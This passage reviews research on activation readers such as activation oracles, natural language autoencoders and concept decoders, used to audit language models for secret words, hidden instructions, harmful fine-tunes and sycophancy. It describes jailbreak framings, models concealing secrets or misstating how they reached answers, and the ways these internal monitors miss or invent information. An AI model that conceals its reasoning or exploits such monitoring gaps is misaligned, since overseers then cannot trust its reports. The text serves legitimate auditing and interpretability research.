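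This explanation seems incomplete to me. The models still gave bad advice within their topics, and a description can score a 3 under the grading rules by naming the topic and hinting that something about it was off. The result is good evidence that an oracle can help identify the topic of a fine-tune, but much weaker evidence that it can detect harm, since a model fine-tuned on sound medical advice might get the same description.

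The oracle matched the Activation Difference Lens, an older method designed for this kind of comparison, even though it had never trained on differences between activations. The older method needed about 100 trial runs to set one of its parameters for each task. However, the insertion formula discards the length of each vector, so the oracle receives identical input for a slight change and a drastic one in the same direction. An auditor who wants to know how much a model has changed would have to measure that separately.

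### What was new in these tests

All four games used new networks, but these were fine-tuned copies of the model that the oracle had trained on, so most of their basis should have survived. The fine-tuning was also mild, with ordinary chat making up 90% of the data for the secret-word and gender models. Karvonen and colleagues describe their benchmarks as simplified and narrow, and point out that realistic post-training changes a model in many more ways. No oracle was tested on a new model family, since each read only its own base model or a fine-tune of it.

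The questions differ more in how new they were. Nothing in the training data asks for a secret word, but the gender question is close to a rewording of a training question, since one of the seven classification datasets asks whether a text is about a man or a woman. That similarity can't explain the whole result, because an oracle trained only on the system-prompt data still scored 91% at its best learning rate. The question about the hidden instruction resembles the system-prompt data, which also concern instructions the target is following, although those instructions weren't in code.

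The secret-word and gender games probably required the most generalization, because their answers exist only in the target's fine-tuned weights. The hidden instruction is a less extreme case, since the prompt contains it in encoded form. In another test of knowledge stored only in weights, the targets were fine-tuned on facts about invented people, and the oracles for the three open models scored about 14%.

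All of these scores depend on choices that an auditor would find hard to make. For each secret-keeping game, Karvonen and colleagues wrote two versions of the oracle's question and used the one that worked better on a separate set of validation prompts. This avoids choosing a question by its test score, but it requires models whose secrets are already known. The scores also depend on which activations the oracle receives. In the secret-word game, the oracle trained only on system-prompt data scored 4.4% when given the vectors from every token of the prompt and 21.6% when given only the vector at the start of the assistant's reply. That difference is as large as the gap between the full oracle and the logit lens.

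*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle to choose between "evaluation" and "deployment" to find out whether a model believes it is being tested. Because the order of the options can affect the answer, it repeats the question with the options swapped and averages the results.

The researchers also knew there was a secret word to ask about. An auditor with an unfamiliar model would have no particular reason to ask about one. Anthropic notes that an oracle can't be relied on to reveal things nobody thought to ask about.

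### Repeating the secret-word game

The score of 21% came from a single oracle for Gemma-2-9B. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) repeated the game with four oracles. Each oracle had 6,000 trials, which combined 20 secret words, 100 prompts for the target and three wordings of the question. Each oracle also scored the 20 possible words directly, a test in which random guessing would be right 5% of the time.

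| Target model and its own oracle | Free answer | Choice among the 20 words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% |

The game therefore works on several models, provided that each has its own oracle. Most wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words. The oracles often wrote something generic, like "secret" or "password", which drew probability away from the right word. A wrong free-text answer is therefore weak evidence that the activations lack the information. The multiple-choice format is more accurate, but an auditor can use it only with a list of possible answers.

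Other details of the set-up changed the results just as much. Accuracy varied about tenfold from one secret word to another. With Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy was 6% using vectors from halfway through the model, about a seventh of the accuracy using vectors from three quarters of the way through. Half depth had worked better in the original experiments, so the best layer for one model isn't necessarily a good one for another.

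An auditor also needs to know which answers to believe. Torrielli and colleagues asked the oracles to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, but the ratings did not help identify the right answers. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B wrote 100 almost every time, and the one for Qwen3.6-27B gave higher ratings, on average, to its wrong answers. Sampling 20 answers and counting how often the most common one appeared worked much better. This method separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.89, and it needs no list of candidates or labelled examples.

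All of these oracles were trained on a version of the target that had no secret yet. An auditor without such a version might train an oracle on the suspect model instead, but Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that this can make the oracle worse at revealing the secret. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to keep one of five words secret, then trained oracles on activations from either the original model or the secret-keeping copies. On the copies that gave hints most freely, the original model's oracle named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a copy with a different secret scored 71%, and those trained on a copy with the same secret scored 35%.

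These scores are higher than those of Torrielli and colleagues partly because the activations came from the target's replies, which often contained clues. Surprisingly, the oracles with the most relevant training did worst of the three. A linear probe could still find the word in the failing oracles' own activations, so the information had reached them, but training had taught them not to report it. This may be because the secret was present throughout their training but was never the right answer to any question. This failure differs from those on unfamiliar networks, and making the training networks more similar to the target wouldn't fix it.

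*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) tested the publicly released Qwen3 oracles on safety questions beyond these games and found that they gave vague answers, and invented details when pressed to be specific. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that better training data modestly reduced both problems.

### Forcing answers through a short list of concepts

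An oracle's answer gives no indication of what in the activations led to it. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, tried to make answers easier to check by splitting the reader in two. An encoder reduces each activation a to a short list of concepts, and a decoder, which is a language model, answers questions using only that list. The decoder's input is

a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc · a + b)

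W_enc and b score the activation on each of 32,768 concepts. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the others to zero, and W_emb turns the result into a vector that fits the decoder. The encoder never receives the question, so the 16 concepts it keeps have to be useful for many questions.

The encoder and decoder first train together on 48-token passages of web text. The target processes the first 32 tokens, the encoder receives the activations from the last 16 of those, and the decoder predicts the rest of the passage. The encoder then stays fixed while the decoder learns to answer multiple-choice questions about what the target assumes about a user, such as their marital status. A separate language model writes a description of each concept from examples of text that activate it.

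Huang and colleagues trained on 78 attributes of users and held out two, gender and age. On these two, the concept decoder was about as accurate as a LatentQA decoder that received the full activations, as long as the first stage of training had covered at least 36 million tokens. The held-out questions were about new subjects but had the same format as the training questions. Three other tests used different kinds of question.

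The first used jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful instructions. The researchers applied three kinds of jailbreak to 50 harmful requests and asked the decoder what the assistant was thinking about. When the jailbreak presented the request as part of a dream, the decoder's answers mentioned the harmful action 50% of the time, compared with less than 30% for LatentQA and for asking the target itself. But on another jailbreak, the decoder did more than three times as well when it received the full activations, so the list of 16 concepts must have left out something important. Huang and colleagues tried three wordings of the question and reported the best one for each method and jailbreak. Choosing the wording from the test results is more generous than choosing it on validation prompts.

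In the second test, the target had to name a large prime, such as the 9,950th, and the prompt included the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". The researchers asked the decoder whether the assistant was using any shortcuts. The version with full activations revealed the hint most often, closely followed by LatentQA. The target itself usually claimed to have used a clever mathematical trick. The activation readers clearly beat prompting here, but the prompt was a direct question rather than the unfinished user message that worked so well in the secret-keeping games.

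For the third test, the researchers added a vector for one of 58 concepts, such as oceans, to the target's activations on the message "Hi." The concept decoder named the concept much more often than LatentQA or the target did, although it had not been trained on altered activations.

Every test used the same target model that the reader had trained on, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without any fine-tuning. These results are therefore evidence only about new questions, whereas the auditing games also changed the network.

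The list of concepts lets a user check a surprising answer. When the target refused harmful requests, its refusals usually expressed concern for the user's safety, but about half of the decoder's answers mentioned legal liability. In 48 of 50 cases, the description of one of the most active concepts included legal contexts and responsibility. I don't find this very convincing, because the description also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept might be active on many prompts unrelated to liability.

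A second example has better support. Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked what the model was considering besides numbers, the decoder mentioned dates and times in about 30% of its answers, and date-related concepts were among the most active more than 90% of the time. Earlier research found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects this error, which suggests that the decoder identified a real cause.

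## Moving an activation reader to another language model

The activation readers in the auditing games were all trained on the model they were reading or on that model before fine-tuning. Auditors who receive a new model every few months would rather not train a new reader each time. In 2026, several groups tested how well an existing reader works on other models. These ranged from light fine-tunes of the original model, where the shared basis should help, to models from other companies, whose activation coordinates may not mean the same thing.

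### Training a natural language autoencoder

The most systematic test on fine-tunes used natural language autoencoders (NLAs). An NLA has two parts, which both start as copies of the target model. The *verbalizer* receives a fixed prompt that asks for an explanation, with an activation h in place of one token, and writes a description. The *reconstructor* takes this description and outputs a vector ĥ. It keeps only the target's layers up to the one that h came from.

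Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the copies can't start on this task directly. The verbalizer has never received a middle-layer activation as an input token, so it writes nonsense. They begin instead with supervised training. They give Claude Opus 4.5 a set of passages that break off at random points and ask it to summarize the features a language model would use to predict the next words. For a passage on Korean history that ends with "Annals of the Jos", Claude notes that the text has to finish the dynasty's name. The verbalizer learns to write Claude's summaries from the activation at the break, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This typically gives a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.3 to 0.4.

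The two parts then train together. The reconstructor's task is an ordinary regression from descriptions to activations. The verbalizer is harder to train because its output is a string of separate words, so gradients can't pass back through it. It learns by reinforcement learning instead, with the reward

reward = −|h − ĥ|²

For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sample several descriptions of the same activation and compare their rewards. Suppose four descriptions give errors of 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7. The average is 0.6, so training makes the first description more likely and the last less likely.

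This takes a lot of compute, and each NLA covers only one layer of one model. On Gemma-3-27B, joint training took 576 processor-hours (a day and a half on 16 H100s) and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. The Qwen3-8B activation oracle took about ten processor-hours, but Qwen3-8B is less than a third the size of Gemma. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies the same recipe to Qwen3-8B, with 500 rounds of joint training.

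Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write in an appendix that their NLAs seem to transfer well between fine-tunes, but that they "did not study this carefully". When they audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had a hidden goal, they trained a new NLA starting from that version.

### Light and heavy fine-tunes

Blasi Núñez and colleagues studied this transfer in October 2026, using the public NLAs for four models. For each model, they took 20 fine-tunes from the secret-word game and measured how well the original NLA could rebuild the fine-tunes' activations. The inputs were ten neutral sentences, such as one about a train departing, and ten prompts designed to extract the secret word.

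They also measured the activation shift, which is the squared change in an activation relative to the original model's usual variance. They first scaled all activations to the same length, so the shift measures only changes in direction. The table gives the median shift and the mean change in FVE over the 20 fine-tunes.

| Original model | Neutral prompts: shift | Neutral prompts: FVE change | Secret-word prompts: shift | Secret-word prompts: FVE change |
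|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.088 | +0.091 | 0.300 | +0.101 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.097 | +0.045 | 0.263 | −0.019 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.101 | +0.048 | 0.516 | −0.045 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.177 | −0.075 | 0.720 | −0.309 |

Reconstruction was about as good on the Qwen and Gemma fine-tunes as on the original models. Gemma's small losses on secret-word prompts were not statistically significant for any fine-tune. Reconstruction worsened much more for Llama. However, Llama's NLA had the highest FVE before the move to fine-tunes, and after the loss it still did about as well as Qwen's NLA on the original Qwen.

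The gains for Qwen don't necessarily mean that the NLA describes the fine-tunes better than the original model. The FVE formula divides by the variance of the original model's activations, so FVE can also rise because a fine-tune's activations vary less and are easier to predict.

The size of the shift explains only part of the pattern. Llama had both the largest shift and the largest loss, but Gemma-3-27B lost only 0.045 despite a shift of 0.516. Across individual activations, Llama's NLA lost 0.28 of FVE per unit of shift, while the others lost at most 0.10. At 0.10 per unit, Llama's shift of 0.720 would account for a loss of only about 0.07. Its NLA therefore seems less robust to a given shift, and nobody has explained why. Measuring the shift is still a useful check before reusing an NLA, because it requires only running both models on the same prompts.

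The study included five other fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B. Three had learned to give harmful advice on a narrow subject and one had a more conversational tone, and none of these four showed a significant change in FVE. The fifth was Qwen2.5-Coder, whose developers trained the same base model on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly code, and then taught it to follow instructions. Despite the shared base model and identical architecture, the original NLA reconstructed Qwen2.5-Coder's activations so poorly that Blasi Núñez and colleagues consider the NLA unusable on that model.

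Good reconstruction also doesn't show that an NLA has captured what fine-tuning changed. On neutral prompts, the shift was around 0.1 for three of the four models, so an NLA that perfectly rebuilt the original model's activations would still get an FVE of about 0.9. To find out what changed, it makes more sense to give the NLA the difference between the two models' activations.

### Describing the difference between two models

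An NLA trains on whole activations, so a difference between two activations is a new kind of input. Blasi Núñez and colleagues first tested, within one model, whether NLAs can describe the result of adding and subtracting activations. They took analogies such as "Paris is to France as Tokyo is to Japan", added the activations for "France" and "Tokyo", and subtracted the one for "Paris". At the best token position, 80% to 87% of descriptions mentioned the fourth word, here "Japan", and almost none mentioned the subtracted word. Because "Tokyo" alone might suggest "Japan", they repeated the analysis on just the analogies where descriptions of the third word by itself never mentioned the fourth, and the rate was still 77% to 82%.

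They then subtracted the original model's activations from those of the secret-word models, using prompts unrelated to the game. The reader's descriptions of these differences named the secret word for most of the models. The best positions to read were before the user's message, in the standard system prompt and the tokens that mark who is speaking. Activations there are the same whatever the user writes, so an auditor doesn't need to design a prompt or let the suspect model write anything. But some words, especially "book", appeared in descriptions of nearly every fine-tune, so a description is of little use until the auditor compares it with those of other fine-tunes.

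The next test repeats the fourth auditing game, in which an agent has to work out what narrow, harmful advice a model has learned. Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained a new activation oracle for Qwen2.5-7B to compare it with the NLA and the Activation Difference Lens. They also included an agent with no access to activations that could send up to five prompts to the two models. The grades run from 1 to 5.

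| Fine-tuned on | Activation Difference Lens | Activation oracle | NLA | Prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Mean | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

All three methods that use activations beat prompting. The NLA did worst of the three, partly because of its writing style. Its descriptions usually open with a label for the genre and format, such as "blog-style article", and mention the subject of the fine-tuning only in passing. The agent mistook the repeated labels for the main finding. I wouldn't put much weight on the order of the methods, since there are only three fine-tunes and the oracle's grades range from 2.00 to 4.73. The Activation Difference Lens did best on average, even though it requires no training.

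Finally, Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained two of the NLAs further on activation differences, with a bonus whenever a description included the right word. The training data came from six secret-word models and a larger number of analogies. On seven models with new secret words, the share of descriptions that included the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma-3-12B. The Qwen descriptions still rarely included other models' secret words, so the NLA had not just learned to list likely words.

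Gemma's smaller gain may reflect its training data. The differences used for training came from a single token before the user's message, where each model gives the same vector for every prompt. The Qwen NLA also became less likely, on average, to mention that the model was hiding something, which an auditor who didn't know about the game would want to know. The test shows generalization only to new fine-tunes that play the same game.

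### One reader for several model families

Moving an activation reader to another model family requires translating that family's activations. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (May 2026) uses a single language model, the decoder, to answer questions about many target models. A trained adapter converts each activation into a series of vectors that take the place of word embeddings at the start of the decoder's prompt. Each layer of each target model needs its own adapter.

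The researchers' *full training* has two stages. In the first, the decoder stays frozen while the activation adapter learns, from about 469,000 short texts, to produce vectors from which the decoder can reproduce the text behind the activation. In the second, the activation adapter and a LoRA adapter on the decoder train together on about 951,000 questions and answers about such texts. In *adapter-only transfer*, the researchers freeze a decoder that has learned to answer questions about one target, along with its LoRA, and train only a new activation adapter for the next target.

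The table compares the two on 1,500 questions. ROUGE-L measures how much of the wording matches a reference answer, and BERTScore measures similarity in meaning. Both are 1 for a perfect match.

| Target | Reader | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B, full training | 0.254 | 0.344 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B, LoRA learned on Llama, new adapter only | 0.260 | 0.347 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, full training | 0.286 | 0.379 |
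| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B, full training | 0.274 | 0.369 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B, LoRA learned on Qwen, new adapter only | 0.257 | 0.346 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Activation oracle built from Llama | 0.273 | 0.362 |

Adapter-only transfer loses no performance in one direction and a little in the other. The skill of answering questions about activations therefore seems to carry over between model families once an adapter translates the activations. With full training, the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen decoder also read activations from two Gemma models and the 34-billion-parameter Yi-1.5, with BERTScores of 0.354 to 0.377.

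In the default design, the adapter has 241 million trainable parameters, compared with 132 million in the decoder's LoRA, so "adapter-only" training is not a small adjustment. It reuses part of a reader but still depends on training data from the new model, which has to process the training texts before the adapter can learn anything. The saving is mostly in compute. Because the activations can be stored, training a 4-billion-parameter decoder to read Gemma-3-12B took 11.6 processor-hours per pass in the second stage, compared with 26.5 for a reader built from Gemma itself.

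Larger decoders generally did better. For Llama activations, ROUGE-L rose from 0.239 with a Qwen decoder of 0.6 billion parameters to 0.274 with 4 billion, 0.283 with 8 billion and 0.296 with 14 billion. The 8-billion decoder beat the 4-billion one on three of four text measures and was almost level on the fourth. (The paper's prose says that it did worse on all four, which contradicts its own table.)

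All of these scores are low, and they mostly reflect whether the reader got the topic right. Two language models judged a sample of the answers. On factual questions, they found the topic at least partly right in 64% to 70% of answers but the details in only 24% to 30%. For example, when a news item described Syria redeploying its security forces in Lebanon, the reader answered that Lebanese forces were moving into a refugee camp. The judged answers to factual questions apparently come from Qwen3-4B reading its own activations, so the loss of detail isn't due only to changing model families. None of the questions ask about hidden goals or anything else absent from the text.

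### Does a model read itself best?

If a model could describe its own internals better than any other model could, a shared reader would always be at a disadvantage. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) call this possible advantage in self-description *privileged access*. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, they tested for it by training different models to explain the same target, Llama-3.1-8B.

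Each explainer was trained on features from a sparse autoencoder. A feature is a direction in the residual stream, and the explainer learned to produce a label describing the text that activates it. Where the vector sizes differed, a trained linear map converted between them. The tests used held-out features and two new kinds of input: whole activations and differences between activations. A language model graded the descriptions of held-out features. For the other inputs, a simulator used the description to predict how strongly the vector would respond to each word of a text, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real responses. All scores are out of 100.

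| Explainer | Held-out features | Whole activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random initial map | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained map | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
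| Llama-3.1-8B without training (SelfIE) | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

Qwen scored only about six points below Llama on held-out features, but less than half as much as Llama on whole activations, where even copying the label of the most similar training feature worked better than Qwen. The outside reader had learned the training task but generalized much worse to a new kind of input, and testing only on held-out features would have hidden most of this difference.

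Llama-3-8B, an earlier release, explained the target as well as the target itself did, so these results don't show that a model has special knowledge of itself. Having similar activations seems to matter more than being the same model. In support of this, the 70-billion-parameter explainer's score on whole activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8 when Li and colleagues pre-trained its linear map to make the target's activations resemble the explainer's own on the same text. They didn't try this with Qwen, whose map started from random values, so the table probably understates what a well-aligned reader from another family could do.

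This may also explain why *Universal Activation Verbalizer* found so little difference between model families. Its first training stage performs a similar alignment, and its 14-billion-parameter Qwen decoder slightly outscored Llama-3.1-8B at reading Llama's activations. However, its questions are about the content of short texts, which may be easier for a decoder from another family to recover than the meaning of a single direction.

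A reader still needs less training data when it is the same model as the target. After training on 0.8% of the features, Llama, the target, reached 71% of its final grade on held-out features, while Qwen reached 35% of its own.

Li and colleagues also trained explainers to predict the results of interventions, this time with Qwen3-8B as the target. One task inserts an activation from "Rome is the capital of" while the target processes "Paris is the capital of", and the explainer predicts whether and how the target's answer changes. The Qwen explainer was exactly right 64.0% of the time and the Llama explainer 54.1%. In the other task, the explainer predicts the effect of removing a hint from a multiple-choice question, and the Qwen explainer scored 83.4% and the Llama explainer 58.1%. The larger gap in the second task may not come from reading internals, because a fine-tuned copy of Qwen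 presumably still gives many of the same answers as Qwen and could do well by answering the question itself.

Behavioural studies give mixed evidence on whether a model can explain or predict its own behaviour better than other models can. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers help predict its behaviour more than explanations from models in other families do, even when those models are stronger. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were each trained on data about their own behaviour and on data about the other's. Each model predicted its own behaviour as well as the other model predicted it. Neither study gave the explainer any activations, so both are only indirect evidence about activation readers.

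### Reusing an unmodified reader

All the readers so far that came from a different model family than the target were trained on the target's activations. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) instead left the public NLA for Qwen2.5-7B unchanged and translated other models' activations into a form it could use.

Kim and colleagues' system has a shared space of 3,072 dimensions. Each model has one linear adapter into the space and another out of it, and all models share the small networks between the adapters. To read a Llama activation, the system maps it into the shared space, then out into Qwen2.5-7B's coordinates, and gives the resulting vector to the NLA. Kim and colleagues trained the shared parts on four models together, then froze everything and added a fifth model, OLMo-2-7B, by training only its two adapters. This required OLMo's activations on ordinary text that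 the other models had also processed, but no labels or questions. About 10,000 text positions were enough to match OLMo's activations to the other models' almost perfectly.

To test the descriptions, a classifier used them to identify which of nine groups a text came from, such as mathematics, toxic comments or harmful requests. The classifier was trained on the NLA's descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B's own activations. It was right 95.3% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B, 88.2% to 94.4% for the four models used to train the shared space, and 84.9% for OLMo. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

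This is a coarse test, since even a linear probe in the shared space could identify the group for 95.4% of OLMo's activations. Kim and colleagues' examples suggest that descriptions of translated activations are less accurate in their details. For what appears to be one health article, the description from Qwen2.5-7B's own activation mentions a cancer-prevention trial. The descriptions from translated activations mention ageing and cancer for Llama, prostate-cancer imaging for SmolLM2, and a debate about diet for OLMo.

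The models were also chosen for compatibility. Before training, Kim and colleagues fitted a simple linear map from each candidate to a reference Llama model and checked how often the map matched a text to itself among 4,096 options. Candidates scored either at least 90% or at most 5%, and only the high scorers entered the study. The results therefore don't apply to every pair of models, although this check would show in advance which pairs won't work. A network may be unable to use the translated activations even when the match is good. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) reports a failed transfer between two Pythia models even though the translated activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the real ones.

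Apparently no one has published a test of an activation reader on an unseen model family without any adaptation. Such a test is often impossible because the models' activation vectors differ in length, but it could be run between Llama-3.2-3B and Falcon3-3B, for example, whose vectors both contain 3,072 numbers. If the argument about shared bases is right, the reader would do about as well as guessing. The nearest evidence is the failure on Qwen2.5-Coder, which is much more closely related to the reader's original model than any model from another family is.

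## Controls: is the reader reading or guessing?

A correct answer from an activation reader is informative only if the reader couldn't easily have got it another way. Most of the readers in the last two sections are language models, which contain a lot of world knowledge and will write a plausible sentence whatever vectors they receive. They can score well in three ways without reading anything about the target's state.

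One shortcut is text inversion, where the reader recovers the input text and answers from that. Suppose the target has processed the message "I've revised for weeks and I still feel sick about tomorrow." A reader that recovers those words can report that the user is nervous about an exam, but so could anyone with the transcript. Activation oracles are heavily trained in this skill, since more than half of their training examples involve recovering nearby tokens.

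A reader can also answer from its own background knowledge. If an oracle built from the Chinese model Qwen3 lists facts that Qwen3 is withholding about a censored topic, the oracle may already know those facts. Jakkli and colleagues concluded in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* that this knowledge dominated the oracles' answers on censored topics. On some prompts, an oracle revealed more when it received no activations.

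Finally, an answer can be too vague to be wrong. For example, "The model is working through the steps of a calculation" is true of nearly every mathematical transcript. In the same study, a language model judge rated roughly half of 77 answers about reasoning problems as vague or generic.

### Questions that the text can answer

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, showed that some popular tests don't distinguish reading from guessing. (This is not the group that compared Llama and Qwen as explainers.) They took LatentQA's questions about relations, such as the currency of a country mentioned in the text, and gave the same model the text and the question without any activations. With Llama-3.1-8B, this text-only baseline averaged 64%, the same as a LatentQA reader. With a Mistral model, the baseline averaged 68%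 and the reader 61%.

They then tried text inversion directly. One copy of Llama learned to reconstruct texts from their layer-15 activations, and an ordinary copy answered the questions from the reconstructions alone. This method also averaged 64%. LatentQA readers could therefore get their scores by text inversion alone, though the result doesn't prove that they do.

### Facts that exist only in the weights

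A better test needs answers that the text doesn't contain, so Li and colleagues built PersonaQA, a dataset about invented people. They fine-tuned the target on these people's biographies and interviews, then gave it a prompt about one of them. The reader, which had never trained on the biographies, had to report one of six attributes, such as the person's country or favourite food.

The dataset has three versions. The table gives accuracy for Llama, averaged over the six attributes.

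| Version | Facts about each person | Text-only baseline | LatentQA reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Typical for someone with that name | 15.2% | 32.7% |
| Shuffled | The same facts, reassigned among the people | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Fantasy | Invented names and invented answers | 0% | 0% |

The reader's apparent success on the original version mostly disappears when names no longer give clues to the facts. On targets that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones, so it was evidently guessing from the names.

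The researchers also fine-tuned the reader itself on a larger set of invented people. It then scored 24% on a target that had learned about them and 27% on one that had not. Random guessing would score at least 10%, because each attribute had at most ten possible answers. But a reader that reported only the target's knowledge should have done much worse on the second target.

Karvonen and colleagues responded by making their own version of the shuffled dataset, because the original wasn't public, and testing their activation oracles on it. It has 100 people, with 500 biographies and interviews for each. The target's prompt is just "My name is" and the name. On the three open models, accuracy was about 5% for an untrained copy of the model and about 14% for the full oracle. On Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35%, but oracles trained on different data mixtures scored about the same there, so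 the higher score doesn't show that a broader mixture helps.

It is unclear whether 14% is a poor score, because nobody knows how much information the activations contain. Karvonen and colleagues note that a linear probe averaged only 25% in the earlier study. They also found that their fine-tuned target models correctly answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the people but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions, so the knowledge may not be robustly encoded.

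Neither figure establishes the best possible score. The probe was trained on only 160 people and tested on 40 others, so it could have missed information that was there. The 80% shows that the facts are in the weights, but a model that has only just processed a name may not yet have retrieved that person's favourite board game. Unlike the LatentQA readers, the oracles do recover some facts that are absent from the text, but the test can't show how many available facts they miss.

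### The same words in a different state

Jakkli and colleagues tested the public Qwen3 oracles on three safety-related tasks where text inversion can't help. The oracles performed at or near chance on all three.

In the first, the target had to answer an arithmetic problem without writing out any reasoning, and the oracle had to predict the answer before the target gave it. The oracle kept producing the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, even when the right answer was −8,369.

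The second task concerned sycophancy. In ten transcripts, a hint about the user's preference had changed the target's answer from A to B, though its written reasoning never mentioned the user. Ten other transcripts had no hint. The oracle distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.60 when given activations from the whole reply. A probe reached 0.77, but it was tested on its own training examples.

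The third used word problems with or without a key piece of information. One version might give the length and width of a swimming pool, and the other only its area. The researchers found 54 phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that could appear in the target's reasoning about either version. The tokens were identical, so only the activations could reveal which problem the target was working on. The oracle gave the same classification for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. It never identified the missing information, and when nothing was missing, it reported that something was 59% of the time.

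The oracles did somewhat better at explaining why a model was about to reconsider its reasoning. About 10% of their answers were correct and specific, or 5% after excluding cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text. To check the successes, the researchers changed an earlier mistake in the target's reasoning while keeping the words at the test position the same. Whenever the oracle updated its answer correctly, it was repeating a keyword from just before that position. In one case, the target switched from checking 17 × 23 with an algebraic identity to checking the last digit. The oracle's answer reflected the switch, but "units digit" appeared just before the test position.

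The oracles did better on tasks closer to their training. For instance, before the target's writing visibly changed, an oracle detected a "pirate" vector that researchers had added to the target's activations. It also chose the right reason for a change of mind in 66% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the words at that position, a difference of about three questions out of 15.

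### When the measurement hides a signal

Some of these failures may have been measurement errors. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al.) found that Qwen-based oracles tend to answer "No" to yes-or-no questions whatever the activations are. An oracle that gives "Yes" a probability of 30% on every sycophantic transcript and 10% on every other one will always answer "No". If half the transcripts are sycophantic, its accuracy will be 50%, even though its probabilities separate the two groups perfectly. On a sycophancy task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, but the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83.

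This doesn't fully explain the earlier result on sycophancy, which was already reported as an AUROC. If that figure came from the oracle's final answers, the same bias would have lowered it. Otherwise the difference must come from something else, and 20 transcripts are too few to measure an AUROC precisely. The bias toward "No" also can't explain why the oracle produced the same numbers for every arithmetic problem.

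The amount of input matters too. When asked why Qwen3-8B was about to reconsider, the oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness with the activation from the last token and 2.10 with activations from the last 50 tokens. It needed activations from about 20 tokens to match Qwen3-8B answering the same question from the full text. It is therefore unfair to compare an oracle given one vector with a baseline given the whole transcript.

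Like Torrielli and colleagues, Bauer and colleagues rely on agreement between repeated samples for open-ended questions. In the secret-word game, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only the 19.4% of cases where at least eight of ten samples agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%. For every 1,000 questions, that leaves about 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, compared with 466 and 534 without the filter. An auditor who plans to act on an answer might accept this trade. But agreement only filters out errors that vary from sample to sample, so an oracle that answers "12" to every arithmetic problem would pass.

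They also released AObench, a set of 11 tests for activation oracles. Several come from the studies above, including sycophancy, missing information, the secret word and invented people. Others test whether the oracle can tell which answer the target would give if someone interrupted its reasoning, or whether the target is about to change its answer. Separate tests measure whether the oracle gives specific answers, invents details, and at least gets the subject right. The scores are adjusted so that guessing scores 0.

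The most relevant test here is activation sensitivity. It gives the oracle activations from identical tokens in different contexts and checks whether its answers differ meaningfully. An oracle that relies only on the words at that position will fail, but one that recovers the earlier context from the activations could still pass, so the test doesn't fully rule out text inversion. Many of the open-ended tests also use language models as judges, which Bauer and colleagues found to be noisy. They advise researchers to inspect an oracle's answers themselves as well.

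### Blind spots that training creates

All of these controls test for false successes, but a reader can also fail to report information it has. This happened with the oracles that Bersia and Gaintseva trained on secret-keeping models. The problem was specific to the word present throughout an oracle's training. An oracle trained on a model with the secret "leaf" gave "leaf" a low probability but could still name other models' secrets.

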